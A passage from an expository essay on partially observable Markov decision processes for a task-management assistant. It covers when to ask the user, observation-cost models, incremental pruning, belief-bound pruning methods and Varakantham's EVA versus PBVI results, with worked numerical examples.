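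The quality of the help also matters. Tang and colleagues observe that, at the same probability of need, an assistant can be right to offer a good suggestion but withhold a poor or risky one. If the only free colleague were slow, so that reallocating netted 3 now and 2 later, an assistant that could not ask should wait until $p$ reaches 0.7 instead of 0.4.

Researchers studying machine maintenance ran into these difficulties decades ago. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that simple rules, such as repairing a machine once its wear passes a limit, are usually optimal only if the operator can learn the true state perfectly. With imperfect observations, this simple structure is "invariably lost", even in some models with two states. The answers in the report example are perfect when they come, which may partly explain why its policy is so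 simple.

The best action can switch back to an earlier one as the probability of a problem rises. Mine and Kawai (1982) credit Rosenfield with showing that a policy with four regions is optimal for an inspection and replacement problem. If the operator can only carry on, inspect or replace, at least one of these choices must occupy two separate regions. For an assistant, the best action could go from waiting to asking, back to waiting, and then to acting, in which case no single threshold could define when to intervene.

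The decision can also depend on facts other than the belief. In *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (2026), the operator sees the condition of one component and holds a belief about the other. If the visible component has failed, doing nothing is not allowed, and the operator must replace either that component or both. A rule based only on the hidden component's probability of wear would omit this restriction.

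### Paying to see the state

The question in the report example fits a family of models in which observing the state has a cost. An early one is the cost observable MDP, described by Bayer (1999) in *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes*. It separates actions that only change the world from actions that only return information, and any POMDP can be rewritten in this form. Bayer objected that existing approximate methods addressed only how to act when "lost", and proposed carrying the cost of later observations back to earlier decisions so that an agent could also avoid getting lost.

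Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007), in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, simplify the choice further. In their model, the world produces no observations. At every step the agent either takes an ordinary action or consults an oracle, which may be a person or a very accurate sensor and which tells the agent its exact state for a fixed cost. The report example is a model of this kind when the user always answers. Separating information gathering from other actions makes the value of information easier to isolate, and they used this to solve a problem with hundreds of thousands of state-action pairs. Their first heuristic used the solution of the fully observable problem to weigh consulting the oracle against acting. *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008) added lookahead to this heuristic.

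Later models let the agent act and observe in the same step. In *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021), the agent chooses with each action whether to make a full observation, which reduces its reward. Examples include blood tests in intensive care and phone sensors that drain the battery. One of the paper's algorithms observes at every step until it has learned how the environment changes, then plans when to observe. This gives good guarantees, but an assistant using it would have to question its user constantly at the start. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023) uses the same model and includes a case where planning from only the most likely next state makes the estimated value of not observing arbitrarily wrong.

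Asking is best over a wider range when answers arrive sooner. Suppose the user's answer came back immediately at the first decision point, with no questions allowed at the last. A stalled user's report could then go to the colleague for 6 instead of 5, and an unanswered question would no longer delay the handover. Asking would be best from about 0.10 to 0.84, compared with 0.125 to 0.625 when the answer takes a full step.

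*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) comes closest to modelling a user who sometimes ignores questions. In its model, each action $a$ reveals the full state with its own probability $\beta(a)$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.8 for asking and to 0 for both waiting and reallocating gives the report example. Since $\beta$ depends only on the action, the agent can't learn anything about the state from silence, so the model doesn't fit a user who stops answering because the work is going badly.

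An agent in such a model can summarise its history as the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. The model in *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (Reisinger and Tam, 2022) needs only the last observed state, the time since then and the action in force, because the controller can change its action only after observing the state. For example, "on track when last asked, four days ago, and left alone since" would be a complete record. This restriction suits a patient whose treatment changes at check-ups better than it suits an assistant, which can reallocate a report without asking anyone.

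In *When and Which Sensor to Observe?* (2026), a monitor can request a reading from only one of several sensors at a time. Each sensor reports one part of the state, the request may fail, and any reading that arrives describes the previous step. An assistant faces much the same problem when three people each know about one part of a project and it has to choose one to ask rather than bother all three.

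### Questions that do harm later

A fixed price of 0.5 is a crude way to represent an interruption, which can also make the work itself go worse. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, model this directly. They split the advantage of asking into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{ask}}(u) - V^{\text{no}}(u)\big]}_{\text{delayed effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{no}}(u)\big] - V^{\text{no}}(b)}_{\text{immediate effect}}$$

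Here $u$ is the true state, the averages are over the current belief $b$, and the superscripts show whether the agent has asked. The immediate effect is the gain from knowing the state when choosing the next action, which is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. The delayed effect is the change in future returns that asking itself causes, and it can outweigh the gain.

In the report example, suppose a question has no fixed penalty but lowers an on-track user's chance of finishing from 100% to 95%. The expected loss for that user is still 0.5. A stalled user loses nothing, because they were not going to finish anyway. The expected loss from asking therefore falls as the assistant's estimate of the probability that the user is stalled rises, and the range of probabilities where asking is best widens to between 0.11 and 0.72.

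Gao and colleagues tested their method in simulations of HeartSteps, a programme that encourages people to walk more. They used an existing public testbed of 42 simulated users, each based on one participant's data. Each day the agent decided whether to send a walking suggestion and whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active. Too many messages of either kind reduced engagement, which made later suggestions less effective.

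When surveys did no harm, always asking worked best and choosing when to ask did nearly as well. When surveys did some harm, choosing when to ask was clearly best in some settings and never asking was best in others. The paper's discussion and its description of the panels give the two levels of harm opposite labels, but the layout of the panels implies that selective asking won at the milder level. Selective asking also depended on suggestions having enough effect that knowing the user's commitment could change the decision to send one. Never asking did much worse when the simulation removed the free evidence about commitment that came from the user's daily activity.

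How long an assistant must keep asking depends on whether the answer changes. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent that accepts a penalty to learn its rewards can eventually stop, because its estimates converge, whereas a hidden state keeps changing and may need checking indefinitely. For example, an assistant can learn once how much a user dislikes interruptions, but it has to find out about each new report separately.

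The same difference determines how low an answer rate the agent can tolerate. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent is penalized for asking about its reward and learns it only some of the time. The paper's method still outperformed the competing method when as few as 5% of attempts succeeded, because the average reward stays the same and the agent can keep trying. For the report, even a 25% answer rate is too low, since the assistant has only one useful chance to ask before the deadline.

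## Why are these models slow to solve, and how do belief bounds help?

Unlike the report example, the small task model in Varakantham's thesis is far too big to solve by hand. An assistant could follow $3^{781}$ different plans in it, a number with 373 digits. Almost all of these plans are useless, and exact solvers save time by discarding useless ones early. The belief-bound methods let solvers also discard plans that are best only at beliefs the assistant can never hold.

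### One vector for each plan

A plan with several decisions left consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a shorter plan to carry on with. Kaelbling et al. (1998) work out what a plan $p$ is worth in each hidden state. Leaving out discounting, the value is

$$\alpha_p(s) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{o} O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_{p_o}(s')$$

where $a$ is the plan's first action and $p_o$ is the shorter plan it follows after observation $o$. The list of these values, one for each state, is the plan's value vector. The assistant doesn't know the state, so it averages the entries using its belief as the weights, which gives $b \cdot \alpha_p = \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$.

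At the last decision point of the report example, leaving the report with the user is worth 10 if the work is on track and 0 if it is stalled, which gives the vector (10, 0). Reallocating the report is worth 5 in either case, which gives (5, 5). With $p$ again as the believed probability that the work is stalled, the average values are $10(1-p)$ and 5, the same two lines as before.

With two states, every plan gives a straight line, and with three states it gives a flat plane. The best value at each belief is the height of the highest one:

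$$V_n(b) = \max_p \; b \cdot \alpha_p$$

This function consists of straight pieces and bends upwards where they meet, so it is piecewise linear and convex. A finite list of vectors therefore gives the exact best value at infinitely many beliefs. Kaelbling et al. explain the bend this way: an agent near the middle of the belief space is unsure of the state and can't choose its actions well, so it tends to earn less reward than an agent that is nearly certain.

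### Why plans multiply

Suppose a solver has a set $V$ of vectors for plans with $n-1$ decisions left. To build a plan with $n$ decisions left, it chooses a first action and then one of the shorter plans for each observation. The number of ways to do this is

$$|A| \times |V|^{|\Omega|}$$

The number of observations is in the exponent because a plan has to specify what to do after each of them. Every further decision applies the exponent again, so, as *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes, the number of vectors can grow doubly exponentially with time. With the three actions and five observations of the small task model, the count goes up like this:

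| Decisions left | Possible plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 729 |
| 3 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | about 3 × 10⁷⁴ |
| 5 | about 4 × 10³⁷² |

Small improvements to the model require much more computation. Adding the sixth observation for "no reply" raises the number of possible three-decision plans from 6 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10²⁰. Extra hidden states don't add plans, but they make every vector longer.

A solver doesn't have to write all of these out. Kaelbling et al. point out that it never needs to build a longer plan from a shorter one that isn't best at any belief, because some other shorter plan would do at least as well in its place. So it can prune the set after every step. But if ten vectors survive, the next step still produces 3 × 10⁵, or 300,000, candidates to check, and most of them are useless.

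### Testing a vector

At the first decision point of the report example, the assistant has eleven different plans. It can reallocate the report at once. It can wait and then either leave the report with the user or reallocate it. Or it can ask, and then choose between leaving and reallocating after each of three outcomes ("on track", "stalled" and no answer), which makes eight more plans. Only four of the eleven are ever best:

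| Plan | Value if on track | Value if stalled | Belief in stalled where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the report with the user throughout | 10 | 0 | below 0.125 |
| Ask, and reallocate only if the answer is "stalled" | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0.125 to 0.5 |
| Ask, and reallocate unless the answer is "on track" | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| Reallocate at once | 6 | 6 | above 0.625 |

The other seven are easy to discard because each is worse in both states than one of these four. For example, waiting and then reallocating whatever happens is worth (5, 5), while reallocating at once is worth (6, 6).

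This quick comparison misses some useless plans. Suppose the assistant could also split the report between the user and the colleague, for a value of 7.5 if the user is on track and 4.7 if the user is stalled. No single plan in the table is better in both states, yet at every belief at least one of them is better than splitting. To catch such cases, solvers use a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a candidate vector $w$ and a set $U$ of vectors to compare it with, the program is

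$$\max_{b,\,d} \; d \quad \text{subject to} \quad b\cdot(w-u) \ge d \;\text{ for all } u \in U, \quad \sum_s b(s) = 1, \quad b(s) \ge 0$$

The margin $d$ is how far $w$ exceeds the best alternative in $U$ at belief $b$, and the program finds the belief that maximizes this margin. If the largest margin is positive, $w$ improves on everything in $U$ at that belief. Otherwise, the solver discards $w$. For splitting the report, the largest margin is −0.25, at $p = 0.625$, so the solver discards the plan. If splitting were worth 7.9 and 4.9 instead, the margin at the same belief would be 0.025 and the solver would keep the plan, although it would be best only for $p$ between 0.60 and about 0.63.

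### Incremental pruning

These linear programs take up most of the time in exact solving. *Incremental Pruning* (Cassandra, Littman and Zhang, 2013; first published in 1997) therefore compares solvers by the number and size of the programs they solve. The method it analyses, which Zhang and Liu proposed in 1996, deals with the slowest part of each step, where the solver combines the choices for different observations.

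For a given action $a$, the solver first makes a separate set of vectors $V^{a,o}$ for each observation $o$. Each vector in it is the contribution that one of the shorter plans makes to the total value if the assistant follows it after $o$. A complete plan's vector is the sum of one vector from each set. The set of all such sums is the cross-sum, written with the symbol $\oplus$. The obvious method forms the whole cross-sum and then prunes it. Incremental pruning prunes after every addition:

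$$V^a = \text{prune}\big(\ldots\text{prune}(\text{prune}(V^{a,o_1} \oplus V^{a,o_2}) \oplus V^{a,o_3})\ldots \oplus V^{a,o_k}\big)$$

The result is the same, because a partial sum that is at least as good as another at a given belief remains so after adding the same vector to both.

In the report example, eight plans begin with a question. After the answer "on track", leaving the report contributes (8, 0) and reallocating it contributes (4, 0), so the solver drops reallocating. After "stalled", leaving contributes (0, 0) and reallocating contributes (0, 4), so it drops leaving. After no answer, leaving contributes (2, 0) and reallocating contributes (1, 1), so it keeps both. The solver then forms only two sums instead of eight. Subtracting the 0.5 for asking gives (9.5, 3.5) and (8.5, 4.5), the values of the two asking plans in the table.

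The savings grow with the number of observations. With five observations and ten vectors for each, the full cross-sum has 100,000 members. Suppose pruning leaves 15 vectors after the first addition, 20 after the second and 25 after the third. Incremental pruning then tests 100 + 150 + 200 + 250 = 700 candidates. Cassandra and colleagues show that the set never shrinks from one addition to the next, so no intermediate set is larger than the final one. The work therefore stays small if few plans are useful in the end, but pruning doesn't help an exact solver if a great many are, because it has to keep them all.

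*Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (Feng and Zilberstein, 2012; originally 2004) makes the linear programs smaller. It uses the fact that the sum of two vectors survives only if, at some belief, each is the best in its own set. The solver divides the belief space into regions and prunes separately in each. The regions together cover every belief, so the answer is still exact everywhere.

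*Remote Tracking with State-Dependent Sensing in Pull-Based Systems* (2025) still uses incremental pruning, with much the same linear program. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses an approximate solver instead, on the grounds that the number of vectors grows exponentially and makes exact solving infeasible for large problems.

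### How hard the problem is in general

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the states are hidden. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. When the states are visible, finding the best policy takes only polynomial time.

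The small task model helps to explain why memory is not the obstacle. From one known starting belief, a program can follow one sequence of actions and observations to the deadline, record the result and reuse the same memory for the next sequence. Five decisions give about 150,000 sequences, which a computer can search easily, but twenty give about 7 × 10²², which is too many to search. The program also has to repeat the search for each new starting belief, whereas a set of value vectors covers all of them.

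Finding a policy that is only slightly worse than the best one can also be hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy close to the best one for every POMDP unless P = PSPACE. (P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and P = PSPACE would imply P = NP.) They add that fast methods may still do well on many particular problems.

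Researchers have therefore looked for features that make a problem easier. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) assume that a fixed rule can be used to identify the true state from the latest observation alone, and that the result is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. The readings in the invented version of the task model satisfy this with $\rho = 0.7$, since taking each reading at face value is right at least 70% of the time. For a fixed $\rho$, they can find a policy within any chosen distance of the best in quasipolynomial time, which is longer than polynomial but much shorter than exponential. The exponent in their bound on running time is proportional to $1/\rho$. If the assistant never gets any evidence about whether a certain colleague is free, its chance of identifying the full state halves, so the exponent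 doubles.

Their condition does not restrict how the state changes from one step to the next. In personal assistant problems, these changes have a lot of structure because people make progress gradually.

### Beliefs that the assistant can never hold

Varakantham and colleagues based their 2005 methods on this gradual progress. If the assistant knows roughly where a user started, it can rule out most beliefs for the next few steps. In Varakantham's example, a user who is in one place now is very unlikely to be five miles away in five seconds. An ordinary exact solver still computes what to do for every possible belief at every step.

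The better version of the plan for splitting the report is best only when the assistant's belief $p$ that the user is stalled is between 0.60 and about 0.63. If $p$ could never exceed 0.58, the assistant would never use this plan. It would also never reallocate at once, which is best only at still higher beliefs. To remove both plans, the solver adds the constraint $p \le 0.58$ to the linear program. Neither plan then has a positive margin at any allowed belief.

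In the tiger problem, the full solution of Kaelbling et al. also covers beliefs that an agent starting from even odds will never hold. They remove those parts after solving the problem, which leaves a simple policy of listening until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. Varakantham and colleagues work out which beliefs are reachable before solving the problem, which can reduce the solver's work.

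The calculation has two passes. The first runs forwards from the starting beliefs and, for each step, finds a region containing every belief reachable at that step. The second runs backwards from the deadline, as usual, but prunes each step's set of vectors only over that step's region.

Restricting the region in this way does not make the resulting plan worse. Suppose the solver has kept a best plan for every reachable belief at step $t+1$. From any reachable belief at step $t$, every action and observation leads to one of those beliefs, so the solver has the right continuation for every branch and calculates the exact value. The same argument then applies at step $t-1$, and so on back to the start. The argument holds as long as the region contains every reachable belief. Including unreachable beliefs only slows the solver down, but if the region leaves out a reachable one, the solver may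 miss the best plan.

### Dynamic states

The simplest of the methods, dynamic states, removes states that the process cannot have reached yet. If $S_t$ is the set of possible states at step $t$, the next set is

$$S_{t+1} = \{\, s' : T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in S_t \text{ and some action } a \,\}$$

In Varakantham's example, the user starts at 0 or 0.25 and gains at most one level per step. At step 2 the user can have reached 0.50 at most, so 0.75 and 1.00 are impossible. At step 3 only 1.00 is impossible, and from step 4 every level is possible.

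The solver can safely leave out a plan's values in states outside $S_t$ at each step $t$, for two reasons. A belief at step $t$ gives those states zero probability, so their values don't affect the plan's expected value. The values in states inside $S_t$ depend only on later values inside $S_{t+1}$, because the probability of moving anywhere else is zero.

If a solver treats the 25 combinations of progress and time as one fixed set, each vector has 25 entries. The assistant knows the time, so only five entries can matter at any step, and the limit on progress reduces this to three at step 2. More importantly, some observations also become impossible. If true progress is at most 0.50 and readings are at most one level too high, the assistant can't read 1.00 at step 2. A plan made at step 1 then needs four branches instead of five. With ten surviving vectors, this reduces the number of candidates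 from 300,000 to 30,000.

The method removes only states whose probability is exactly zero. If users could gain two levels in a step, only level 1.00 would be impossible at step 2, and no level would be impossible at step 3. If users had even a one-in-a-million chance of jumping to any level, dynamic states would remove only the states with the wrong time.

### Dynamic beliefs

A state that is unlikely but not impossible can still have a limit on its probability. The dynamic beliefs method calculates an upper and a lower limit on each state's probability at each step. The upper limit, or cap, is more useful in most of these examples.

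By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state $s'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$ is a ratio of two linear functions of the old belief $b$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s c(s)\,b(s)}{\sum_s d(s)\,b(s)}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the probability of receiving $o$ if the process was in state $s$, and $c(s)$ is the probability of receiving $o$ and arriving in $s'$. For every action and observation, the solver maximises this ratio over all old beliefs that sum to one and stay within the caps from the previous step. The largest result is the new cap for $s'$.

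One might try to solve the problem by ranking the old states by $c/d$ and giving each as much probability as its cap allows, starting with the highest ratio, until the total is one. This can give the wrong answer. Take three old states, each with a cap of 0.5, and these invented values:

| Old state | $c$ | $d$ | $c/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

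Ranking by $c/d$ puts half the probability on A and half on B, for a ratio of 0.70. Putting half on A and half on C gives a higher ratio, 0.47/0.55 or 0.855, even though C has the lowest ratio of the three. The observation is so unlikely from C that C's share of the probability hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on A.

This error is dangerous because, with a cap of 0.70, the solver would ignore reachable beliefs between 0.70 and 0.855 and might discard a plan that is best there. Varakantham warns that ranking by $c/d$ can miss the maximum, but the example in the thesis doesn't show this because both methods give 0.765. To save time, a solver could safely use the highest single ratio, here 0.9, as the cap. It is never too low, and it is exact when the old beliefs have no caps below one.

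#### Finding the right order

The correct method ranks the states by a different quantity. Let $x_k$ be the probability given to old state $k$ in the best solution, and let $y$ be the maximum ratio. Define

$$z_k = y\,d_k - c_k$$

The Lagrangian conditions, which any solution to a constrained problem like this must satisfy, introduce one number $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. They also introduce a non-negative number for each limit, $\bar\mu_k$ for the cap on state $k$ and $\mu_k$ for the floor at zero. Varakantham's conditions then come to

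$$\frac{z_k}{d \cdot x} = \begin{cases} \lambda - \bar\mu_k & \text{if state } k \text{ is at its cap} \\ \lambda & \text{if it is between zero and its cap} \\ \lambda + \mu_k & \text{if it gets nothing} \end{cases}$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every state, the states at their caps have the lowest $z$ and those that get nothing have the highest. So the solver should fill the states in order of increasing $z$.

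The values $z_k$ depend on $y$, which the solver doesn't yet know. But each $z_k$ is a straight line when plotted against $y$, so the order of the states can change only where two lines cross. With $N$ states there are at most $N(N-1)/2$ crossings, which divide the possible values of $y$ into at most $N(N-1)/2 + 1$ intervals. Within an interval the order is fixed, so the solver can fill the states in that order and calculate the ratio. If the ratio lies inside the interval, the solution is consistent. The solver checks the intervals from the highest values of $y$ to the lowest and stops at the first consistent solution.

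In the three-state example, $y$ must be between 0.4 and 0.9, the lowest and highest values of $c/d$. The only crossing in that range is between B and C, at about 0.51. Above the crossing, the order A, C, B gives 0.855, which is inside the upper interval and is therefore the maximum. Below the crossing, the order A, B, C gives 0.70, which is outside the lower interval.

This computation takes polynomial time. A problem with 100 states has at most 4,951 intervals, and each requires sorting 100 numbers. The solver repeats this for every state, action, observation and step, but this is little work compared with evaluating every possible plan.

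The caps then become extra constraints in every linear program. Each program gets slightly larger, but fewer vectors remain after pruning, so the next step of the backward pass has fewer to combine. Varakantham and colleagues added their bounds to both incremental pruning and the region-based version.

### Dynamic disjunctive beliefs

Dynamic beliefs takes the highest cap over all actions and observations, so a single rare observation can make the cap useless. To see this, suppose the user starts at 0 or 0.25, and the assistant's belief in 0.25 is at most 0.1. The assistant waits. Over one step the user gains a level with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put. Readings are as noisy as before (true with probability 0.7, one level too high with probability 0.3). These are the limits on its new belief:

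| Reading | Belief in 0 | Belief in 0.25 | Belief in 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.278 to 0.300 | 0.700 to 0.722 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.811 to 1 | 0 to 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All readings pooled | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

After a reading of 0.50, the belief that the user has really reached 0.50 is at most 0.189, since an overestimate from 0.25 is much more likely. But a reading of 0.75 can only be an overestimate from 0.50, so it makes the assistant certain that the user has reached 0.50. Although that reading has a probability of at most 1.5%, it raises the pooled cap to 1. The other pooled limits are no better, and dynamic beliefs removes nothing here beyond what dynamic states had already removed.

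The pooled region also contains beliefs that no reading could produce. For instance, it includes the belief that assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three levels, although every possible reading rules out at least one level.

In 2007, Varakantham and colleagues introduced dynamic disjunctive beliefs, a method that keeps a separate region for each combination of action and observation. "Disjunctive" means that the belief lies in one region or another. In the example, waiting produces four small regions. Two of them are single points, and the solver needs to keep only one plan for each.

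(For the pooled lower limit, both the 2007 paper and the thesis print the largest of the separate lower limits. This must be a misprint for the smallest. The largest lower limit for 0.25 in the table is 0.811, which would exclude the belief after a reading of 0.)

A linear program can only search a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. A single program covering all the separate regions would therefore also search the beliefs between them, which the method is meant to leave out. So the solver runs the pruning once for each region and keeps every vector that survives in at least one of them. With three actions and five observations there are up to 15 regions, so each step needs more linear programs. But each program searches a smaller area, and fewer vectors survive overall, which saves work at the next step. In tests on task management problems, the savings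 outweighed the work of running the extra programs.

Each region is labelled only with the latest action and observation, so there are at most 15 regions at any step. A separate region for every full history would give 15 regions after one step, 225 after two and 3,375 after three. The tradeoff is that the regions are somewhat larger, since each has to contain the beliefs from every history that ends with the same action and observation.

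Asking the user should undo the pooled caps just as the rare reading does, though this is an inference that Varakantham and colleagues don't discuss. If the model distinguishes replies from ordinary readings, a truthful and exact reply makes the assistant certain of the user's progress. Every level the user could have reached therefore gets a pooled cap of 1 as soon as the assistant is allowed to ask. With separate regions, each possible reply adds a single point, and the limits that apply after waiting stay the same. The disjunctive version can therefore help an assistant that can ask questions more than one that can only watch.

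### Where the bounds stop helping

Varakantham applied these methods only to problems with a finite horizon and left infinite horizons to future work. The forward pass gives each step its own region, and the backward pass starts from the last step, which an open-ended problem doesn't have. Kaelbling et al. note that the value function of an open-ended problem may also need infinitely many vectors. Reachable regions also tend to grow with time. In the task example, every level of progress is possible from step 4 onwards, so the dynamic states method is most useful early in a task.

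The methods also need a restricted set of starting beliefs. If a user installs the assistant halfway through a project and it has no information about how much is done, every level of progress is possible at the first step and every cap is 1. The disjunctive version can still rule out some beliefs, because a reading of 0.25 excludes every level except 0 and 0.25 wherever the user began, but the other two can rule out almost none. Varakantham wants guarantees for a task management policy to hold for every possible starting belief, but with belief bounds they hold only for the starting beliefs that the designer included. If the assistant starts from any other belief, the solver may have discarded the plan it needs.

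The same can happen if the transition function is wrong. If the model allows users to gain at most one level per step and a user gains two, the assistant may reach a belief that the solver left out when choosing which plans to keep. An ordinary exact solver would at least have kept the best plan for that belief under the model.

Belief bounds don't change the worst case either. If a process can jump from any state to any other and its observations are accurate, dynamic states and dynamic beliefs remove nothing, and the time spent calculating the bounds is wasted.

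## How fast are the solvers, and how close to optimal?

Belief bounds remove only plans that the assistant could never need, and on a large task management problem the solver still has too many plans left. Varakantham therefore combined the bounds with Expected Value Approximation (EVA), which also discards plans that are barely better than the alternatives. This loses some reward, but the designer can set a limit on the loss beforehand.

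### Dropping plans that add little

EVA adds one term to the linear program that solvers use for pruning. A candidate vector $w$ must now satisfy

$$b\cdot(w-u) \ge d + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } u \in U$$

and the solver keeps it only if it can find a belief $b$ where $d$ is zero or more. In other words, a plan has to beat every plan kept so far by at least the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at some belief. EVA also begins with a smaller set. An exact solver starts by adding the best plan for each state the assistant might be certain of, whereas EVA adds only one plan, the one that is best in the most of those states.

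In the Friday report example, the better version of the plan to split the report improved on the other plans by at most 0.025. An exact solver keeps it, but EVA with a tolerance of 0.03 discards it. With only the original four plans and a tolerance of 0.2, EVA would drop "ask, and reallocate unless the answer is 'on track'", leaving three. The assistant would lose at most 0.17, at $p = 0.58$, and nothing at beliefs below 0.5 or above 0.625.

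One round of pruning loses at most $\varepsilon$ in value. When the solver discards a plan, some plan it has kept is within $\varepsilon$ of it at every belief, and adding more plans later can only narrow the difference. But the solver prunes several times for each decision, and the errors add up.

For a given action, incremental pruning starts with one set of vectors for each observation. After pruning, each set is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Combining two sets adds their errors together, and pruning the result adds another $\varepsilon$, so every set after the first contributes $2\varepsilon$. The error for the action is then at most

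$$\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon(|\Omega|-1)$$

A final round of pruning compares plans that start with different actions. It adds another $\varepsilon$, which brings the total for one decision to $2\varepsilon|\Omega|$.

Errors from later decisions don't grow as the solver works backwards. The value of a plan includes an average of later values, and an average of several errors can't be larger than the largest of them. For a horizon of $T$ decisions, the bound is therefore

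$$\text{total loss} \le 2\varepsilon|\Omega|T$$

With a tolerance of 0.01, five observations and five decisions, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.5. In the Friday report example, where a finished report is worth 10, asking one question subtracts the same amount from the reward. A designer who wants to lose no more than 0.1 can set the tolerance to 0.002. The real loss should usually be smaller than the bound, because the bound assumes that every round of pruning does as much damage as it can. Adding a sixth observation for "no reply" raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.6. Planning 20 decisions instead of five, still with five observations, raises it to 2.

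### Planning for a sample of beliefs

Varakantham compared EVA with point-based value iteration (PBVI), a leading approximate method at the time. PBVI chooses a finite set of beliefs and keeps only the best vector at each, so it never has more vectors than beliefs. The agent uses the same vectors at all other beliefs, where they may not be the best ones. The error bound for PBVI is

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\varepsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

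where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for a single action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The remaining term, $\varepsilon_B$, is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen one. This distance adds up the differences in probability over all the states, so beliefs of 0.40 and 0.45 that the user is stalled are 0.1 apart.

Suppose the rewards range from 10 for a finished report to −1,000 for a forbidden action, every belief is within 0.1 of a chosen belief, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The bound is then 1,010 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40,400, which is too large to be useful for judging a policy that earns between 0 and 10. If the forbidden action has a reward of minus infinity, the bound is infinite. The policy may still be excellent, since a good assistant never takes the forbidden action, but the formula still includes the penalty. EVA compares the values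 of the plans directly, so its bound doesn't depend on the range of rewards.

PBVI's bound is also slow to calculate, because finding the belief farthest from all the chosen ones is a non-linear optimisation problem. In tests on two robot navigation benchmarks, Hallway and Hallway2, Varakantham and colleagues found that the bound stopped improving once PBVI had about 30 beliefs and became impractical to calculate at about 1,000. Part of the problem is that PBVI chooses beliefs it can reach from its starting point, while the bound covers the whole belief space, so it counts errors at beliefs the agent will never hold.

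### Results on task management problems

Varakantham ran the solvers on ten task management problems, with a limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours) for each. Neither of the two exact solvers finished any of the problems, and neither did EVA alone. Exact pruning combined with any one of the three belief-bound methods didn't finish any either, although Varakantham and colleagues had reported in 2005 that belief bounds made exact solvers about ten times faster.

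EVA with dynamic disjunctive beliefs, which keep a separate region for each action and observation, often finished in under 100 seconds. On problem 8, with a tolerance of 0.01, it was 66.9 times faster than EVA with dynamic states and 33.4 times faster than EVA with dynamic beliefs. This means dynamic beliefs were only about twice as fast as dynamic states on this problem, so most of the gain came from keeping the regions separate. This is consistent with rare observations having made the pooled caps useless.

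EVA failed on its own partly because Varakantham set low error tolerances in these tests, from 0.01 to 0.03, to show what the belief bounds could add. In their 2007 paper, Varakantham and colleagues report that EVA alone solved task management problems within the time limit when they allowed a large enough error.

The difference between 100 seconds and several hours matters in an office. In the hiring demonstration, the system computed a new policy each time it assigned a task, so slow planning would have delayed the people waiting to start.

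The thesis reports only computing times for these ten problems. It doesn't give their rewards, so it is hard to tell whether a tolerance of 0.01 was strict. It would be strict if a finished task were worth 10, but very loose if it were worth 0.1. The tests also involved no users and provide no evidence that the policies would reduce late work or interruptions, or do better than a simple rule such as asking after two quiet days.

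### Results on standard benchmarks

Varakantham also compared EVA with PBVI on five problems without infinite penalties. Most were robot navigation problems, and one was based on the board game Scotland Yard. PBVI ran first, and its error bound was then set as the limit for EVA. On Hallway, EVA was 59.6 times faster than PBVI, and 27.3 times faster with that limit halved. On Hallway2, calculating PBVI's error bound took 143 seconds, about a quarter of PBVI's planning time.

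A guarantee limits only the worst case, so two policies with the same bound can differ in the reward they actually earn:

| Problem | EVA, same error bound as PBVI | EVA, same running time as PBVI | PBVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.416 | 7.416 | 7.416 |
| Hallway | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.122 |
| Hallway2 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.038 |
| Scotland Yard | −0.377 | 0.214 | 0.073 |
| Tiger-grid | −1.62 | −1.420 | −1.692 |

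With the same error bound, EVA's policies earned less than PBVI's on three of the five problems. With the same running time, they earned more on four and the same on Aircraft. (The thesis counts all five as wins.)

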